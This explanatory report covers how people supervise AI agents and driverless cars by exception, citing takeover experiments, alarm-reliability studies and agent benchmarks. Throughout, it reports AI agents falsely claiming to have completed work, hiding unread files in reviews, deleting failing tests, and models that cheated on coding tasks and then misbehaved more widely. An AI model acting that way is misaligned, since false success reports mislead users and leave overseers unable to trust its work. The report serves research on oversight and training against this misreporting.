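A car's requests for help are usually about its surroundings. The Waymo car in Austin requested confirmation of whether the vehicle in front of it was a school bus with active signals, in effect a check on its own reading of the scene. The equivalent from an agent would be a message that it had sent the refund but could not confirm that the payment went through. Greenblatt almost never saw agents express this kind of doubt about their own work.

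People often have to correct an agent before it asks for help. In Anthropic's data, 32% of human interruptions were to provide missing technical context or to correct the agent. Like the count of test drivers' takeovers in California, this figure does not show how many problems the machine would have missed.

To ask for help at the right moments, an agent needs to estimate when its work is likely to be wrong. The 53% accuracy in Cuadron and Gupta's review test suggests that current agents would do this poorly, at least on code that already looks finished. They might ask about correct work nearly as often as broken work, and the person answering would learn little from the questions.

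### Training agents to admit failure

If training caused part of the problem, different training might reduce it. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting that it had failed. Impossible tasks are useful here because the developers know that any claim of success is false.

The results since then are mixed. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the later GPT-5 always admitted that it could not download a nonexistent document, a situation close to the one OpenAI trained for. But it often did not mention that its file reader was broken. The newer GPT-5.6 models rarely disclosed the gaps in their OverclaimBench reviews.

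This does not show that the training had no effect, because nobody has published results for the same models without it. One possible reason for the difference is that a missing document clearly prevents the agent from continuing, while in a long review nothing stops the agent and it just quits reading. A model could learn to admit that a document is missing without learning to admit that it left a review unfinished.

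Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction will be enough, because models face pressure to appear finished throughout later training. They cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks then misbehaved more widely. Standard safety training removed the misbehavior in chat-like tests, but not when the models worked as agents.

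Rewarding admission on ordinary tasks is also harder than it sounds, because admitting a failure must earn more than falsely claiming success does on average. If a grader gives 1 point for success and detects a false claim with probability *d*, claiming success after a failure earns 1 − *d* points on average. With a grader that detects 30% of false claims, an admission would have to earn more than 0.7 points.

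With that much credit for admitting failure, the agent has much less reason to do the work. Finishing a difficult task would add less than 0.3 points to what it could earn by giving up immediately, so training might produce an agent that gives up too readily. If the grader detects 90% of false claims, an admission needs to earn only a little over 0.1 points, and the agent still has a strong reason to finish the task. Better checking during training therefore helps more than generous credit for honesty.

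Rewarding an agent for pausing to ask for help has the same difficulty. If the reward is too large, the agent will ask about everything, and if it is too small, the agent will carry on and guess. The developers would also need to know which attempts would have failed without the pause.

Smyth and colleagues recommend comparing the agent's report with trustworthy evidence from its full record of actions. A grader given only the final message cannot check whether the agent opened the files. Even a grader with the full record may give the whole attempt a single score, which still rewards a misleading sentence in an otherwise successful run.

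OpenAI has also tried a method called "confessions", which avoids part of this trade-off. The model writes a separate report about how well it followed its instructions, and the developers reward that report only for honesty. Admitting a failure in the report does not lower the score for the main answer, so the model has less to gain from hiding it.

The main report can still contain the false claim, so a confession is useful only if someone reads it or software passes it on to the user. Rewarding honesty also does not give the model information it lacks. The agent that said it had repaired a user's missing database tables apparently had not noticed that its routine discarded every instruction, so its confession could have been honest and still reported that the tables existed.

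## How people respond to automation that signals its limits or stays silent

When an AI agent falsely tells a customer that a refund went through, the customer has no warning to act on. Researchers have studied people in similar positions for decades, though mostly drivers and pilots rather than users of AI agents. Their experiments measure how much harm a missing warning does and how different kinds of error change the way people use a machine afterwards.

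### Failures with and without a warning

Most of the driving experiments use a takeover request, a signal that tells the driver to resume control. Researchers measure how long the driver takes to brake or steer, and how safe the maneuver is. McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, summarize their review of 83 such studies. Drivers reacted sooner when they received a request. Receiving a request was among the strongest influences on takeover time, along with how much time the situation allowed, previous practice at taking over, and whether the driver was holding something.

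There was less evidence that requests make the maneuver itself safer. The review was inconclusive about their effect on braking and following distance, and drivers who received a request made more rapid steering corrections. Few researchers had studied silent failures, although they had contributed to several fatal crashes.

McDonald and colleagues ran a simulator experiment with 64 people aged 19 to 65. Each person rode in a convoy of three automated vehicles at 65 mph, one second behind the vehicle ahead. After five miles, that vehicle either braked unexpectedly or changed lanes, revealing a stalled car. One group heard and saw a takeover request, while the other received no warning. Everyone experienced an urgent and a milder version of both events. In the stalled-car event, drivers had 5 seconds before a collision in the urgent version and 10 in the milder one.

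Urgency clearly affected how people responded. The missing warning had no statistically significant effect, though median takeover times were longer without it in every condition. McDonald and colleagues consider this a best case for silent failures, because they had told participants to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused. They also excluded the 11 drives, out of 256, that ended in a crash. If most of those crashes followed silent failures, the exclusion would have hidden part of the missing warning's effect.

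Alambeigi and McDonald (2023) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence*, apparently from the same experiment. They found that silent failures lengthened takeover times only slightly on average. But silent failures also led to more abrupt maneuvers and a shorter minimum time to collision (the closest the car came to impact, measured in seconds). Alambeigi and McDonald judged these effects large enough to matter for safety.

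A small delay can have this effect because a car at 65 mph covers nearly 50 feet in half a second. The two analyses may also have reached different conclusions because the earlier one tested for statistical significance and the later one estimated the size of the effect. In both, the urgency of the situation mattered more than the warning.

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) covers only silent failures, so its results can't show how much a warning would have helped. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds supervised a simulated car on bends at about 18 mph. The steering drifted in 28 different ways, which would have taken the car off the road in about 2 to 20 seconds. In half the trials, participants also listened for target letters in a stream of speech.

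Participants left the road in only nine trials, or 0.25%. Each extra second before the car would leave the road added about 0.64 seconds to their reaction time, so they reacted more slowly but still had more time left when they took over. The listening task reduced the time left by about a tenth of a second.

The conditions were favorable because there was no traffic, participants were looking ahead with their hands loosely on the wheel, and they experienced failures repeatedly. Mole and colleagues used the results to model a wider population of drivers and predicted that about one in 100 silent failures would take the car off the road. They describe this figure as a lower bound. For failures that left only two seconds, the model predicted that 1.3% would take the car off the road without the listening task and 4.4% with it.

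They then added one second of delay, roughly the difference other research had found between drivers new to takeovers and those who had already experienced one. On two typical bends, the predicted share of failures that ended outside the lane rose to over 75%. Because the prediction is so sensitive to delay, it is a poor estimate of the real risk, but it does show that even an attentive driver has little time to spare.

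DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes an experiment on a German test track in which 49 people rode in a car that they believed was driving itself. A safety driver in the passenger seat was actually steering with a hidden joystick. The participants read, answered emails or did something else of their choice instead of watching the road, as a Level 3 system allows. They first received a takeover request that either was a false alarm or came with a message about a faulty sensor. A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without warning.

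Nobody took over both safely and in time. Six people took over late but just kept the car from leaving its lane completely, while 40 took over too late or did not react. When the car gave a clear request, people had their hands on the wheel after 5.1 seconds on average, but four never tried to take control.

Participants in Leeds and on the German track both faced a drifting car with no warning, but only those in Leeds had the job of watching the road. The studies also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, a person responsible for 40 machines is more like the rider answering emails than the driver watching the road. A warning may save someone who is already watching closely only a fraction of a second, but someone doing something else may not look up without it.

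### Showing how reliable the automation is

To issue a takeover request, a system must determine that a problem is serious enough to interrupt someone. Alternatively, it can continuously show how well the automation is performing and let the person decide when to step in.

Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, compared two systems in a driving simulator at the University of Toronto. One gave a takeover request 6 seconds before a failure, and the other continuously displayed the automation's reliability. Drivers could predict only some of the failures from cues outside the car. Both systems improved takeovers compared with no display. In the predictable failures, drivers appeared to take over sooner and more safely with the continuous display than with the request. A likely reason is that seeing the reliability fall made them look up early enough to notice the cues on the road.

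Seppelt and Lee showed drivers how close adaptive cruise control was to its limits, and McGuirl and Sarter showed pilots how a decision aid's confidence in its advice changed. In both studies, people used the automation more appropriately when they had this information.

A model of driver behavior by Seppelt and Lee, which McDonald and colleagues review, suggests one reason for this. Drivers whose understanding of the system matches its actual state should respond to a request immediately. Other drivers rely on what they can see, such as the car ahead appearing to grow larger. A continuous display could keep drivers' understanding up to date before any request comes.

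However, if a car has misread the road with high confidence, a reliability display will show high confidence too.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tried to avoid this problem by displaying what the car had detected and what it planned to do. They tested 48 drivers in a simulator whose windshield display showed colored boxes around detected objects, the car's planned path, both, or nothing. Each driver encountered six silent failures, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The display left out the box around the pedestrian or showed a path running into them, so a driver could notice an error the car had not detected.

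Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display did. The average rating was 5.2 and the highest was 7. Drivers took over successfully in about 85% of the events, and none of the displays had a significant direct effect on their success. But drivers with greater awareness succeeded more often, so the boxes may have helped indirectly. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment was more likely than not to miss a medium-sized effect.

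More worryingly, drivers who saw the planned path rated their trust about 16 points higher after the car had failed than drivers without a display did, and those who saw both the path and the boxes rated it 21 points higher (scores ranged from 0 to 91). Seeing the car's plan seems to have increased their trust even though the plan was wrong.

### Compliance and reliance

Human-factors researchers distinguish two ways of trusting a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance means carrying on with something else when it does not. A person may do one without the other, for example by responding to every alarm but constantly checking the machine between alarms.

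Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a machine fails 100 of 1,000 tasks and flags 45 of those failures. If it also gives 30 false alarms, 45 of its 75 warnings (60%) are real. Of the 925 tasks it does not flag, 870 (94%) succeed. A supervisor would have less reason to comply with warnings if there were more false alarms, which would mainly lower the 60%, and less reason to rely on silence if there were more misses, which would lower the 94%.

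Dixon and Wickens found roughly this pattern in 2006. Participants flew a simulated aircraft while monitoring gauges for faults, helped by an alarm that was right about two-thirds of the time. They got worse at monitoring the gauges when the alarm's errors were false alarms. When it missed faults instead, they got worse at their other work, presumably because they spent more time checking the gauges themselves.

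The effects of misses and false alarms are not always separate. In a 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, with an alarm that was 60% reliable, misses affected reliance, but false alarms affected both compliance and reliance. Participants whose alarm gave false warnings also did worse on their other task than people who had no alarm. Someone who has dealt with many false alarms may stop trusting the system, including when it is silent.

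False alarms are sometimes preferable to misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots an aid that warned of conflicts with other aircraft. The pilots were more accurate and did better on their other task when false alarms outnumbered misses by four to one than when the two were equally common. The best balance probably depends on how much harm a missed problem would do and how easily people can dismiss a false alarm.

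People also treat false alarms differently when they can check them. Manzey and colleagues tested this in 2014 with a simulated chemical plant. When most alarms were false and participants could not check them, they ignored many of the alarms. When they could look up more information, they ignored far fewer, but a heavier workload led them to ignore alarms again.

Waymo's assistants can usually check a car's request against its live video. This should help when the request is effectively a false alarm because the car could have handled the situation alone. But the chemical-plant result suggests that staff may become less careful when they are very busy, as they were during the San Francisco power cut.

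In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies and estimated that people do worse with an aid than by hand when the aid is less than about 70% reliable. Reliability explained 41% of the variation in the results, so other features of the task also mattered a great deal. When the aid was poor, people tended to protect their other work, so the task the aid was meant to help with suffered more.

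The 70% figure is not a suitable pass mark for an AI agent's reports. In the customer-service runs that Advani analyzed, agents succeeded about 82% of the time, so a program that wrote "done" after every run would exceed that mark without identifying a single failure. A supervisor needs separate figures for how often a warning is right and how often a report of success is right.

In DEKRA's experiment, participants spent 35% of their time looking at the road and the car's controls during normal automated driving. This rose to about 44% after a false alarm and 54% after the silent error. The increase after the silent error fits the idea that a miss reduces reliance.

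The increase after a false alarm is harder to interpret, because justified requests had a similar effect. Any interruption may have reminded people that they might have to take over. Since the silent error always came second, some of the rise to 54% may have come from experiencing a second incident of any kind. People still spent almost half of their time looking at something else after the car had drifted into the oncoming lane.

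### When the machine reports that the work is done

In *CURA* (2026), a study of an agent that operates a desktop computer, 64 of 71 failed runs ended with a claim of completion. Such false reports should encourage reliance more than silence does, because they leave less room for doubt. But this is an inference from driving experiments that compare a warning with no warning. None of them includes a false message that everything is fine.

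If an agent reports success after every task, its reports contain no information, and an experienced user could learn to treat them like silence. But users can only learn this from failures they discover, and a convincing report makes discovery less likely. Silence is also normal from a car, whereas a user would probably check the work of an agent that stopped without a message.

In the closest experiment so far, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect that failed the automated checks, and in two it had a hidden defect that the checks missed. They told participants at the start that the checks covered only basic functionality.

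Participants easily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident about these solutions as about the ones they had fixed.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants tried to check the code beyond running the required checks, but in 23 of those cases they did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Participants could expose the mistake by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal it. In five of the 35 cases where participants produced evidence of a defect,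 they failed to recognize it.

Seeing a failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious one, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people had the correct task in between, so this result is suggestive at best. After seeing their results from the first three tasks, participants fixed 51% of hidden defects in the second half, compared with 28% in the first, though some of the improvement may have come from practice. Their confidence hardly changed.

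These results are consistent with the inference about false success but don't test it directly. The checks passed in every task with a hidden defect, so there was no comparison group without a sign of success. A passing check is also different from an agent's own claim, and participants may have trusted the checks, the agent or the look of the code. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, even when no experimenter had set the tasks.

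Giving people more information about an agent's work does not necessarily help them find mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking an agent that uses a computer. People given a detailed list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had important effects. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Similarly, the displays in Wang and colleagues' study raised drivers' trust without clearly improving their takeovers.

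Evidence that people over-rely on AI answers is mixed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but did not significantly change it on questions the model had answered incorrectly. The paper interprets this difference as a sign of over-reliance, although people who saw the wrong answers did not do significantly worse than people who saw none.

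*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that raters relied too much on an AI assistant when they saw its full output without a confidence score. Showing them two opposing outputs seemed to reduce this overreliance. But confidence scores did not help in every format. In one test of whether raters used good advice, raters who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and judgments were 84% accurate with a confidence score and 86% accurate without one.

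None of these experiments changes only the agent's final message. A direct test would give people the same failed work with one of three endings: a claim of success, no report, or a statement that the agent could not confirm the result. It would also include successful work, so that checking everything would waste time. Researchers could then measure how often people opened the file or database and how many failures they found. If people checked much less after a claim of success than after silence, developers could improve supervision just by stopping agents from claiming success they had not confirmed, even if the agents got no better at detecting failures. Rewording the reports would do little for supervision if people checked at least as often after a claim of success as after silence.

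## What management by exception needs in order to work

Management by exception began as a way to run a factory office. In *Shop Management*, first published in 1903, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1911) describes a manager swamped by letters and reports, who initials each one because he thinks this keeps him in touch with the business. Under Taylor's "exception principle", the manager would receive only short, comparative reports. An assistant would read them first and point out anything especially good or bad compared with past averages or the standard.

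The reports still covered every part of the work, and someone other than the workers picked out the exceptions. But the workers supplied much of the information in them, on cards they filled in for the planning office. Taylor wrote that the office needed "prompt and reliable" returns, and he discussed how to induce workmen to provide them, evidently because he did not expect accurate reports otherwise.

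Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), trace management by exception from nineteenth-century management to automation. In the mid-1970s, engineers began to apply it to automated systems, with a computer in place of the manager's assistant. In 1988, the researcher Earl Wiener described the rule as leaving managers alone while things go to plan and not sending them messages about normal conditions.

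Dekker and Woods also reproduce a scale of automation based on work by Thomas Sheridan. At one level, the machine acts and must then inform the supervisor. At levels with less human involvement, it informs the supervisor only if asked, or only if it decides to. Users presumably expect an AI agent to tell them about any important failure. But when an agent leaves a failed step out of its report, the same agent that did the work has in effect decided what the user will hear about it.

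### Defining an exception

Lewis (1976), in *Change Identification*, pointed out that management by exception requires a definition of an exception, which the literature rarely gave. Lewis defined an exception as a significant change with an identifiable cause. A dark traffic signal fits this definition well, but a fault that is always present does not. In OverclaimBench, agents left at least one file untouched in about two-thirds of their reviews, so another incomplete review would hardly be a change. A supervisor of agents therefore needs a standard taken from the task, such as "read every file", as well as a comparison with past results.

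Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, which is a disturbance in the process, from an exception, which is a judgment about how well someone is handling it. By their definition, an unlit traffic light is an anomaly. It becomes an exception if the car cannot cross safely without help. A failed test is routine for a coding agent, which can fix the code and continue, but the user needs to know if the agent deletes the test instead.

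Engineers can write rules for many anomalies, but a machine has to evaluate its own performance to recognize an exception in Dekker and Woods's sense. When Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, any evaluation the software made of its driving would probably have contained the same mistake as the driving itself.

### Six conditions

A supervisor can assume that work is going well when no exception is reported only if someone has defined the exceptions and the machine detects them and reports them truthfully. A report is useful only if a person is free to respond and has enough time and context to respond well. The supervisor can't tell from the reports alone whether the machine is failing to detect problems or leaving them out, so someone also has to check cases that it reported as normal.

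| Condition | Driverless cars | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of an exception | Mostly met for blockages, collisions and lost connections | Met for some permissions, but often not for incomplete or poor work |
| Detection | Partly met: good for many faults, weak for misread scenes | Partly met: agents can often identify skipped steps, but miss errors in their work |
| A truthful report | Apparently met in most known cases | Often not met |
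| Spare human capacity | Usually met, but not during a citywide surge | Depends on the user and the number of agents |
| Enough time and context | Usually met if the car can stop safely | Often enough time, but less often enough context |
| A check on cases reported as normal | Partly met, through crash reports, cameras and police | Met only where someone has built or performs a check |

The cars' rating for truthful reporting is the least certain, because companies do not publish the logs that would reveal cases where a car detected trouble but did not report it. The Waymo car that drove into floodwater may be one such case, since it detected the water and the recall report mentions no request for help.

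The ratings for agents are rough too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI systems in real settings. Most of the evidence comes from controlled studies of fairly artificial checking tasks.

What a person sees also limits which mistakes they can catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command. For example, an airline employee might approve a refund without seeing that the agent entered the wrong amount.

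The vehicle companies check their remote staff's work. In letters published by Senator Markey's office, Tesla described random audits of help requests, and May Mobility described regular reviews of its database of remote interactions. These checks can find a bad answer, but they don't cover cases where a car should have requested help and didn't.

Good supervision may also involve more than waiting for reports. Dekker and Woods cite research in which effective supervisors looked for information about the process and how others were managing it.

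### Too early or too late

Dekker and Woods studied the timing problem in air traffic control. In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed "free flight", which would let pilots choose more of their own routes. Pilots would also take more responsibility for staying clear of other aircraft, and controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases, such as a conflict the pilots could not resolve or overcrowded airspace.

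The system did not exist yet, so the researchers invented incidents that could occur in it. For the study they describe in detail, they recruited a pilot, an airline dispatcher and four working controllers who averaged nearly 14 years' experience. They trained the group in the proposed rules using mock pages from future handbooks. The researchers then filmed the participants working through an incident together and marking possible aircraft movements on a radar picture.

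In the incident, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude. It had just announced a climb, so its last reported altitude of about 33,000 feet was no longer reliable. One participant pointed out that the aircraft could be at 37,000 feet. The participants disagreed about whether the pilot would land at the nearest suitable airport or continue toward the airline's home base. A controller suggested asking the airline whether its engine data showed a climb, but another objected that this would take a lot of coordination.

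The participants considered several ways to intervene:

- Controllers could take direct control of all incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart. Others called this a "mad scramble" that might waste airspace.
- Every pilot could announce each maneuver before making it. One controller said that these messages would be a distraction during an emergency.
- Controllers could direct only the aircraft at the front of the stream. But they would not know what the aircraft behind would do, and might push them closer together.
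- They could simply warn everyone about the aircraft without a radio. However, they couldn't say where it was going.

The group agreed on none of these. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything at all, and another suggested that the incoming pilots would have a better view of the aircraft on their own collision-avoidance displays.

Dekker and Woods conclude that controllers cannot decide when to intervene without also deciding how. Early on, controllers do not know which aircraft the problem will affect, so they have to restrict many of them. This is hard to justify, reduces how much traffic the airspace can carry and may overload the controllers. If they wait for better evidence, they may be too late to do much. They may have time to direct only a few aircraft, and will need to give those few detailed instructions.

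The study is better evidence that this dilemma exists than of how often it would occur. It involved six people and an incident designed to be difficult. The researchers set no firm time limit because they wanted participants to consider as many solutions as possible. The claim that time would be short therefore rests on reasoning about the incident, not on measured delays. Dekker and Woods report that the same trade-offs appeared in their other simulated incidents, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure. They also argue that training cannot remove the dilemma, but they did not test whether practice would reduce it.

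Dekker and Woods describe a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could see little of what the control system was doing. The supervisors did not know whether their actions would interfere with its automatic corrections, so they often let problems get worse.

### When the work can be paused or undone

The dilemma is unusually severe for aircraft because they cannot stop in midair. When supervisors can pause the work with little disruption, they can intervene early on weak evidence and then investigate. They can also wait for better evidence if the damage can be reversed afterward.

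Cars get only part of this benefit. Nobody can undo a collision, and although a car can often stop, it may block other people while it waits. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes during the city's power cut.

Some agents' work is much easier to pause and undo. A developer can leave a coding agent stopped overnight and restore an earlier version of the code in the morning. For this kind of work, the dilemma Dekker and Woods describe mostly goes away if the developer learns of the problem.

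Sending money or private information can be hard to undo. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks might not work for some agents, particularly those that take irreversible actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person is not a meaningful safeguard if they arrive after the consequential change or receive the wrong evidence. It adds that steps that only read information may need no interruption. An airline could therefore let an agent look up a fare and prepare a refund on its own, but require a person to check the amount before the agent sends the money.

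False success is a different problem from bad timing. The controllers in Dekker and Woods's study at least knew that an aircraft had lost its radio, but a customer who reads that a refund has gone through has no obvious reason to pause or undo anything. By the time someone discovers the failure, other work may depend on the step that failed. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains of coding requests, existing mistakes made later failures more likely.

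### How many failures stay silent

The machine in the earlier example failed 100 of 1,000 jobs and flagged 45 of those failures, leaving 55 unflagged. Suppose it had detected 90 of the failures and flagged half of them. If it had flagged all 90, only 10 failures would have been left unflagged, and about one in 91 of the unflagged jobs would have failed, rather than one in 17.

Better detection would help much less. If the machine detected every failure but still reported only half, 50 would stay silent.

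The overall failure rate also matters. If a better machine fails only 10 of its 1,000 jobs but still flags 45% of its failures, about one unflagged job in 180 has failed. The absence of a flag is then more reliable, even though the machine reports the same share of its failures. The remaining failures are also harder to find with a random audit, because the auditor has to check more good jobs for each bad one.

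For AI agents, the equivalent question is how often a claim of success is false. The table below breaks down the earlier estimate from Advani's customer-service results by type of task, again assuming that agents announced every task they completed correctly.

| Type of task | True successes | False successes | Share of claims that were false | Share of all runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
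| Airline | 1,404 | About 177 | 11% | 22% |
| Retail | 3,134 | About 421 | 12% | 22% |
| Telecom | 3,608 | 15 | 0.4% | 11% |

The airline and retail counts of false successes come from Advani's rounded percentages, so they may be off by a few. The assumption that agents announce every true success matters more. If agents announced only 80% of their true successes in the airline tasks, about 14% of their claims of success there would be false. If they announced every true success but all the ambiguous airline failures were false successes, the share would be about 15%.

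An airline agent's claim of success is still useful to the supervisor, because it lowers the estimated chance of failure from 22% to 11%. An 11% chance of failure might be acceptable for a restaurant suggestion, but probably not for a refund. In telecom, where the simulated customer could check the system independently, a claim of success lowers the estimate from 11% to 0.4%.

### When many machines ask at once

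Truthful reports are of little use if nobody has time to answer them. Waymo keeps its request rates private, so the rates here are invented. If each of the company's 70 assistants answered one request a minute, together they could answer 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 for each of its 3,000 vehicles.

Call centers estimate waiting with a formula called Erlang C, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators. The load *A* is the number of requests that arrive in an average answering time. With *N* operators, the chance that a new request has to wait is:

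**P = W ÷ (W + S)**

Here *W* = (*A*^N ÷ *N*!) × *N* ÷ (*N* − *A*), and *S* is the sum of *A*^i ÷ *i*! for every *i* from 0 to *N* − 1.

With 70 operators and 3,360 requests an hour, which is 80% of their capacity, about 5% of requests have to wait. At 95% of capacity, about 57% have to wait, but the average delay is still only about ten seconds. The company might see little sign of trouble until the operators are almost fully occupied. While requests exceed capacity, the line keeps growing.

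Waymo counted 829 vehicles in the area of the San Francisco power cut. If each sent a request every five minutes, they would send 9,948 an hour, or 2.4 times what the 70 assistants could answer, not counting requests from the rest of the fleet.

A car that is waiting for an answer cannot keep sending new requests, so the line would eventually stop growing. If each car drove for five minutes after an answer before sending another request, it would wait nearly six minutes for a free assistant and one more minute for the answer. More than half the cars would be standing still at any moment. The real delays may have been quite different, particularly because Waymo's software resolves most requests before anyone answers.

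Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently. Goodall shows how much this matters with an estimate for the United States. If all driving were automated and each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours, 19,072 operators working in shifts could support the entire country. But if every car on the road in Boston needed help at once, that city alone would generate about 147,000 requests. The 397-hour figure comes from Waymo's disengagements in 2018, so it is a poor guide to current demand, but no plausible improvement would let that many operators answer all of Boston at once.

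Smaller batches of requests can also overload staff. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw and Hampshire, 2019) studies how to staff a remote support center when requests arrive in batches. Suppose 350 requests arrive together every ten minutes, and the 70 assistants answer them at the same invented rate as before. The assistants would be idle half the time, yet the last cars in each batch would wait four minutes. Average workload is therefore a poor guide to whether people will be available when a fleet needs them.

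One person supervising AI agents could face the same problem. If 20 agents each ask a question every 15 minutes, and each answer takes a minute, the supervisor has 80 minutes of work every hour. If the agents all use the same broken tool, they may also ask at the same time.

### When a machine should ask

A machine that asks at the slightest doubt wastes people's time, while one that asks only when it is almost certain to fail will miss many problems. In principle, it should ask when:

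**chance of a mistake × harm that an answer would prevent > cost of asking**

If asking takes one minute of a person's time and the answer would prevent a mistake that wastes an hour, the machine should ask whenever the chance of that mistake is above one in 60. For a mistake that wastes 100 hours, the threshold falls to one in 6,000. The threshold should therefore be much lower for a payment than for a draft email that the user will read before sending.

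The harm done by an unnecessary request also depends on how busy the people answering are, because each new request may delay those behind it. Waymo set cautious rules for confirming dark signals during its early deployment and later began adjusting them to the size of its fleet. An unnecessary question from a small fleet takes up little more than an assistant's time, but when hundreds of cars are asking at once, it can keep another car waiting at an intersection.

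Advani trained a simple text classifier to identify false successes and measured the trade-off on real data as the classifier flagged more runs for human review. The table below converts his percentages to counts for 1,000 runs, of which about 70 were false successes and the rest true successes.

| Runs flagged | False successes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 14 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
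| 200 | 62 | 138 |

Raising the number of flags from 50 to 100 finds 14 more false successes and adds 36 false alarms. Raising it from 100 to 200 finds only 12 more and adds 88 false alarms. A separate program does the flagging here, but an agent that asks for help would face a similar trade-off unless it could identify its own mistakes almost perfectly.

These numbers hold only if the reviewer recognizes every false success the program flags. But *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review approval requests less well when the requests are too frequent or leave too little time, and false alarms can reduce compliance. Suppose a reviewer recognizes 95% of the false successes among 100 flagged runs, but only 75% when hurrying through 200. The reviewer would find about 47 false successes either way, but would have to review twice as many runs in the second case.

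Sending a supervisor more information can be harmful even if it takes no effort to send or read. In an economic model by Mosenhauer, a firm whose manager overreacts to unusual events may do better by withholding some useful signals from the manager. The firm in the model controls what the manager learns, so the result supports filtering what a supervisor receives, but not letting an agent omit its own failures.

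Dekker and Woods doubt that any fixed threshold will solve the problem. A late alarm leaves a person to take over in the middle of a crisis, and an early one may interrupt them about something that would have resolved itself. They prefer a machine that continuously shows how much difficulty it is having, so that the supervisor can investigate before taking over. A coding agent could report that a test has failed three times while still trying to fix the code. The supervisor would still have to trust those updates and read them for every agent, which uses up some of the attention that management by exception is meant to save.

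Supervisors may not learn the right threshold for intervening from experience, either. Dekker and Woods suggest that controllers may start to intervene earlier after a close call. If nothing then goes wrong, they can't tell whether the intervention was necessary, and they may gradually return to intervening late. Waymo could avoid part of this problem because its cars often resolve a question before a person answers. The company could compare the car's decision with the person's answer to see which kinds of request rarely change what the car does.

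## Checking an agent's work without relying on its report

A supervisor who cannot trust an agent's report needs evidence that does not depend on what the agent says. The most direct evidence is the database, file or program that the agent was supposed to change.

### Reading back the result

If the airline had run an end-state check after the $686 refund, it would have found no record of the payment, whatever the agent told the customer. The check is often an ordinary database query, so it takes very little computing to run, and most of the effort goes into writing it.

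"Refund the customer" is too vague for a program to test. A testable version would require exactly one refund of $686, to the card used for the booking, with no other changes to the account. "Exactly one" and "no other changes" are needed so that an agent fails if it refunds the customer twice or also cancels the return flight. The condition is safest if it is written before the agent starts and stored where the agent can't edit it. The check should also query the payment company's records, because the tool the agent used may confirm payments that never happened.

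Benchmark designers know the right answer in advance, but their checks can still be wrong. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reused office-software tasks in which a script compares the agent's document with a reference copy. The researchers judged that the scripts could not cover every detail and edge case, so they inspected each run by hand.

A check can also pass when the work is wrong, because it covers only what its author thought to test. Greenblatt's unfinished conversion to asynchronous code passed its tests because the program was still running the old functions. A test of the goal would have checked whether the program called the new functions.

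A correct end state also doesn't show that the agent followed the rules. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk and planted one fault in each of 300 otherwise correct runs. In 175 of them, the agent still issued the right refund or correctly passed the case to a human. For example, an agent might skip the eligibility check for a customer who happened to be eligible. Mohammadi chose the mix of faults, so 175 in 300 is not an estimate for real agents. But Advani cites research showing that 27% to 78% of successful runs on an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark broke the required procedure.

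### Comparing the report with the transcript

A transcript check can find skipped steps because it compares the agent's claims with its recorded actions. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues had a program list the files an agent never accessed, and a language model then decided whether the agent had disclosed this in its report.

The researchers ran this last step eight times on each of the 774 incomplete reviews, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a report had claimed the review was complete or just not mentioned the gap. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but the model's task was fairly easy because the program had already established which files the agent had seen.

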